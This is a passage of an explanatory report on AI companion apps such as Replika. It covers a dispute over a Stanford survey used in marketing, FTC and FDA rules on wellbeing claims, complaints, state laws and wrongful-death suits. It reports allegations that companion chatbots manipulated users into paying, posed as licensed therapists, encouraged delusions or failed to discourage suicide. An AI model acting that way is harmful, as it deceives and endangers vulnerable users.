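They also point out that 50% of their participants were men, 37% were women and 13% were neither or did not say. That weakens the blog's description of Replika as an app for lonely young men. But it doesn't show why the participants installed it, and women can want a romantic companion too.

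The two sides misunderstand each other on a third point. Zimmerman and Ruiz had suggested that Replika's users might differ from ChatGPT's because Replika offered romance. The authors call this anachronistic, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. But its release date doesn't affect the critics' point that readers who know only ordinary chatbots might misjudge who took part in the study.

The critics' fourth concern is the researchers' relationship with Luka. Maples and colleagues reply that they communicated with the company only to get information that Stanford's ethics board needed about Replika's mental health features. But someone had to supply the list of users or contact them. 404 Media describes an invitation, posted by a Replika user, in which Replika promised "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". If the invitation was for this survey, Luka also helped recruit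 participants. Such help is common and doesn't mean that the company influenced the results, but the paper should have described it. *Author Correction* (2024), by Maples, Cerit and colleagues, adds that the funding came from a Stanford seed grant.

Finally, Zimmerman and Ruiz argue that Maples should have declared her own company, Atypical AI, which sells AI tutoring. Maples and her co-authors answer that she founded it in 2023, after collecting the data, and that it has no financial connection to the research. The company doesn't sell companions, so this is weak evidence of bias. But it might benefit if people believe chatbots are good for students, and a declaration takes only one sentence, which they did include in their reply.

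The blog also speculates that some of the 30 students were joking. There is no evidence of this, and their higher rate of depression suggests that most were sincere. A stronger criticism is that a survey of existing users can't show that Replika prevents suicide, even if they all answer honestly. In their reply, as reproduced on the blog, the authors defend their data and methods but don't address this problem.

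### What US law requires of a wellbeing claim

In the United States, the main regulator of advertising is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead customers.
2. Customers who are misled are interpreting the message reasonably.
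3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also looks at the overall impression, so a true sentence can be deceptive if it suggests something false.

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must have before making a factual claim about a product. A company that advertises a claim implies that it has good grounds for it. If it has none, it has misled customers about its evidence, even if the claim later proves true. The FTC can therefore ask what evidence the company had when it published the claim, and doesn't need to prove that a chatbot fails to reduce loneliness.

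How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts would consider adequate. For health claims, the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which usually means randomised trials in people. A company that mentions a particular kind of proof, as in "a Stanford study shows", must have at least that proof. If a company quotes a happy customer and readers would take her experience as typical, the company needs evidence that it is.

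Replika's sign-up screen looks vulnerable under these rules. A reasonable user would take it to mean that Stanford researchers found Replika brings people closer to others and doesn't replace those relationships. That claim matters to someone worried about becoming isolated. The company's evidence is a survey that couldn't establish cause and effect, and some of the users surveyed reported displacement. Luka could argue that "reported in association with" makes only a modest claim about what users said, but the words "not displacement" on the same screen weaken that argument. This judgement is based on the published evidence, and the FTC might reach a different one after seeing the company's files.

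The table applies the same rules to some sample wordings. A regulator might interpret the borderline ones differently.

| Wording | What a customer would probably understand | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI that cares" | A slogan, though some may take it literally | Perhaps none, if it is only a slogan |
| "Feel less lonely after a chat" | Relief for a while | Randomised experiments with this product or a very similar one |
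| "Reduces loneliness" | Lasting relief | Randomised trials over weeks or months, with loneliness measured well after a chat |
| "Brings you closer to people" | More or better human contact | Randomised trials that measure human contact |
| "Treats depression" | A medical treatment | Clinical trials, and usually a medical regulator's permission |

Recent FTC cases involving AI have mostly concerned products that allegedly couldn't do what their sellers promised. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, mentions DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado, whose software supposedly recognised AI-generated text. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". An investigator can check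 fairly quickly whether software recognises AI text. It is much harder to establish whether an app makes people less lonely over six months, so companies can claim this more freely.

Customers can sue under state consumer laws, but they may face a heavier burden than the FTC. In California, for example, an appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs must prove a claim is false or misleading, not merely show that the seller lacks evidence for it. To challenge a claim that an AI companion relieves loneliness, a customer would then need something close to a clinical trial.

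Strict rules on factual claims may also encourage companies to stop making such claims. A seller who can't prove that its product reduces loneliness can instead show an attractive character, or promise that an AI friend will never cancel dinner. These advertisements may appeal to the same lonely people without making any claim that can be tested. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a legal and ethical analysis, concludes that the law places few restrictions on a companion if its maker discloses that it is artificial, avoids undue pressure and sells a product that "performs as promoted". The last condition is easier to meet when a company promises less.

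### How "wellness" wording avoids medical-device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether a product is a device depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges partly from the company's labels, advertisements and statements. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease or other condition. Federal law excludes software meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, if that purpose is unrelated to a disease.

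Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical chatbots under different rules. A company that says its chatbot treats anxiety disorder is describing a medical device and may need the FDA's permission to sell it, but one that offers help with relaxing and managing everyday stress is probably selling a wellness product. Loneliness isn't a diagnosis, so a companion company can promise to relieve it without mentioning any disease.

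The distinction is reasonable, because requiring clinical trials for every meditation timer or diary app would keep many harmless products off the market. But customers may not notice it. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), millions of people use chatbots and wellness apps to meet mental health needs, partly because there are too few professionals and treatment costs too much. Someone who can't afford a therapist may use a product sold as a "wellness companion" instead.

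Company leaders sometimes go beyond wellness claims in interviews. Kuyda told Rödder that people could think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", and said that it could reduce suicidal thoughts. Saying that an app reduces suicidal thoughts is much harder to defend as a wellness claim than saying that it helps users reflect on their day. Such remarks don't automatically make the app a medical device, though, especially when they come from someone who was by then only an adviser to the company.

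A company that avoids FDA regulation by selling its product only for wellness must still follow the rules on advertising, so it needs evidence for a promise to reduce loneliness. A company may need the FDA's permission before it sells a device, while the FTC usually acts only after customers have seen the advertisement.

### What regulators and lawmakers have acted on

Of the actions below, the 2025 complaint about Replika is the most direct challenge to a claim that a companion improves wellbeing.

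| Action | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, January 2025 | Allegations | Wellbeing claims and manipulative design |
| Complaint to the FTC about Character.AI and Meta, June 2025 | Allegations | Chatbots that pose as licensed therapists |
| FTC inquiry into seven companies, September 2025 | Study in progress | Effects on children and teenagers |
| Italy's fine on Luka, 2025 | Regulator's decision | Personal data and age checks |
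| California and New York companion laws | In force | Disclosure and suicide safeguards |
| Suits by families and other users | Allegations, some settled | Deaths and other harm |
| State suits against OpenAI, 2026 | Allegations | Safety, and what OpenAI said about it |

The advocacy groups Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode filed the complaint about Replika. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, they allege that Luka promised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation, misstated research and published testimonials from people who didn't exist. Some of these testimonials allegedly displayed real people's social media handles. The complaint also covers claims about language teaching and financial coaching. According to The Luddite, the groups call Luka's use of the student survey "de-contextualized"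 and "cherry-picked" in the complaint.

Other allegations concern the app's design. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that characters allegedly send a blurred "romantic" picture, and when the user taps it, the app asks them to buy the premium version. This would be manipulation even if every advertisement were accurate. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Encode filed the complaint as a petition under the FTC's rules, so the agency doesn't have to investigate or bring a case.

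The complaint of June 2025 also concerns honesty, in this case about chatbots' qualifications. In the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), 22 groups ask for an investigation of character-based chatbots. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots*, the groups allege that Character.AI and Meta presented chatbots as licensed mental health professionals. If the allegation is true, users were misled, including any who felt better afterwards.

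Three months later, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to provide information about their chatbots. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm and enforce age limits. It also asked how they use advertising to inform users and parents about a chatbot's capabilities and possible negative effects. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so an order to a company is not an accusation against it.

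The FTC has yet to publish its report. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that he expected to release it "sometime next year", and that such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market before bringing cases, and says the answers will help the agency judge whether companies' statements are false. So the inquiry might eventually lead the FTC to test wellbeing claims, although that isn't its main purpose. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the agency's separate demands to those two companies in October 2026 to public concern about the risks of the most advanced models.

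Ferguson's caution lets companies keep making weak claims while the FTC studies them. But if the agency brought a case too hastily, it could lose, or punish a company for wording that customers don't take literally. The FTC could reduce the delay by checking specific claims separately, because it doesn't need to study the whole industry to tell whether a sign-up screen accurately reflects a published survey.

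Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) identifies age verification as a central issue, and Kuyda told Rödder that the case was mainly about "simple things" such as an age gate. The fine concerned how Luka handled personal data and restricted children's access, so it doesn't establish that Replika harms adults or fails to comfort them.

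California's AI companion law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They also have extra duties towards users they know to be minors, such as reminding them to take breaks. Mills notes that people can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that the companion isn't human.

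A company could obey both laws and still have no evidence that its product reduces loneliness. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the laws, because the general rules on deception already cover claims that it does.

Many more laws may follow. MLex reported in June 2026 that more than 35 states had introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and that a US Senate committee had unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose argues that blanket bans and age checks would repeat mistakes from social media regulation, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Kuyda would leave standards to the industry and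 its researchers. The history of the student survey gives reason to doubt that this would be enough for advertising, because nobody in the industry has an incentive to correct a study a competitor cites if it makes the whole industry look good.

### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Users and families have sued AI companies across the United States. At least 20 wrongful-death cases had been filed by June 2026, according to MLex. In two of the best known, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot, sued Character.AI, and the family of Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both families allege that the companies lacked adequate safeguards. Character.AI called Setzer's death tragic and promised more safety features.

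The main questions in these cases are whether a company designed its product carefully enough, warned people about the danger and contributed to a death. These are separate from whether chatbots usually relieve loneliness. Similarly, a medicine that helps most patients can kill one because its maker left a warning off the label.

Mills reports that companies have settled five wrongful-death cases, and writes that the legal actions against companion platforms establish "concrete legal liability". The settlements don't establish liability, because no court has to decide whether the allegations are true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and painful for everyone.

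States have also begun to sue. Florida filed a broad civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more states sued the company in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, that the chatbot encouraged delusions, and that it assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

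The states' case is partly about whether OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe is true. To win on that point, the states would have to show that OpenAI misled people about the risks, but not that ChatGPT makes the average user lonelier. ChatGPT is also a general-purpose assistant, so a judgment against OpenAI would not settle what Replika's maker may promise lonely customers. It could still make other companies more careful about calling a chatbot safe before they have tested it on people in distress.
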